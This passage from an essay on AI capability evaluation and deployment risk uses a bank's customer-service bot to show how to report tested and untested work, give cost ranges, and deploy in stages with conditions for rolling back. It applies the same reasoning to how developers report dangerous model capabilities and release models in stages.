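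Much of the disagreement is about whether progress on well-specified tasks carries over to messy ones. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, finds this unclear because much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR lists this as a reason its estimate might overstate the acceleration. Claude's improvement on loosely specified coding tasks suggests that much of the progress does carry over, but code is still easier to check than a negotiation or a design review.

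The reversals are modest evidence that replacing workers with AI takes longer than test scores suggest, at least where the work has hidden faults or depends on unwritten facts. They are much weaker evidence about danger. They provide no evidence about harm that needs only one success in many attempts, and they do not rule out AI speeding up its own development while people still do the parts it can't. They offer some reassurance about long harmful projects, but only until a newer model can keep such a project coherent, and not when a skilled person uses AI for only the steps they find difficult.

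### Reporting risk when part of the work is untested

A risk estimate should state which work somebody tested, give a range for the work that nobody tested, and set conditions in advance for expanding or reversing the deployment. For the bank's bot, the first two parts could be as short as this:

> We tested simple questions and disputed charges, which make up 99.5% of requests. We expect errors on these to cost about $62,500 a year. We have not tested calls about fraud in progress. Our fraud team thinks the bot could fail on 5% to 40% of them, which would cost between $100,000 and $800,000.

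The range is a guess, but it is far more useful than an overall accuracy of 98%, and it shows where to test next. The bank could play recordings of last year's 500 fraud calls to the bot and count how many it recognises. This would be faster than waiting seven months for 300 new fraud calls. If the bot recognises all of the first 300 recordings, its true miss rate is probably below 1%, which is about the rate needed for the split between bot and staff.

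The bank could then deploy the bot in stages:

1. The bot drafts answers, and staff check and send them.
2. The bot answers simple questions alone and passes on everything else. Nobody loses a job.
3. The bot also answers disputed charges. Some agents move to other work, but the bank can call them back within a week.
4. The bank makes the smaller team permanent, after at least six months without a callback.

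Each stage needs a condition for moving on and another for going back. During the third stage, for example, the bank might decide to call agents back if the bot misses three fraud calls in a month. With about 42 fraud calls a month, a bot that misses 1% of them would trigger the recall in fewer than one month in 100, while a bot that misses 10% would trigger it in about four months out of five. To apply the rule, the bank has to find the missed calls, which it can do by comparing later fraud claims with the bot's records.

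Developers can report dangerous abilities in a similar form, listing the abilities they tested, the tools and number of attempts they allowed, and the evidence they withheld. Reporting a range is especially important near a threshold, where "1.3 to 3" leads to different precautions than "less than two". Developers would release a model in stages, from internal use to a small group of customers to general release, with conditions for withdrawing access. They can quickly withdraw a hosted model, but they can't recover a model's weights after publishing them for anyone to download.

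An employer's ability to reverse course weakens over time, even without any announcement, because agents moved to other work forget procedures, miss rule changes or leave. The bank should therefore count every month how many people could still take over the phones, and delay the fourth stage if there are too few to cover the busiest week.
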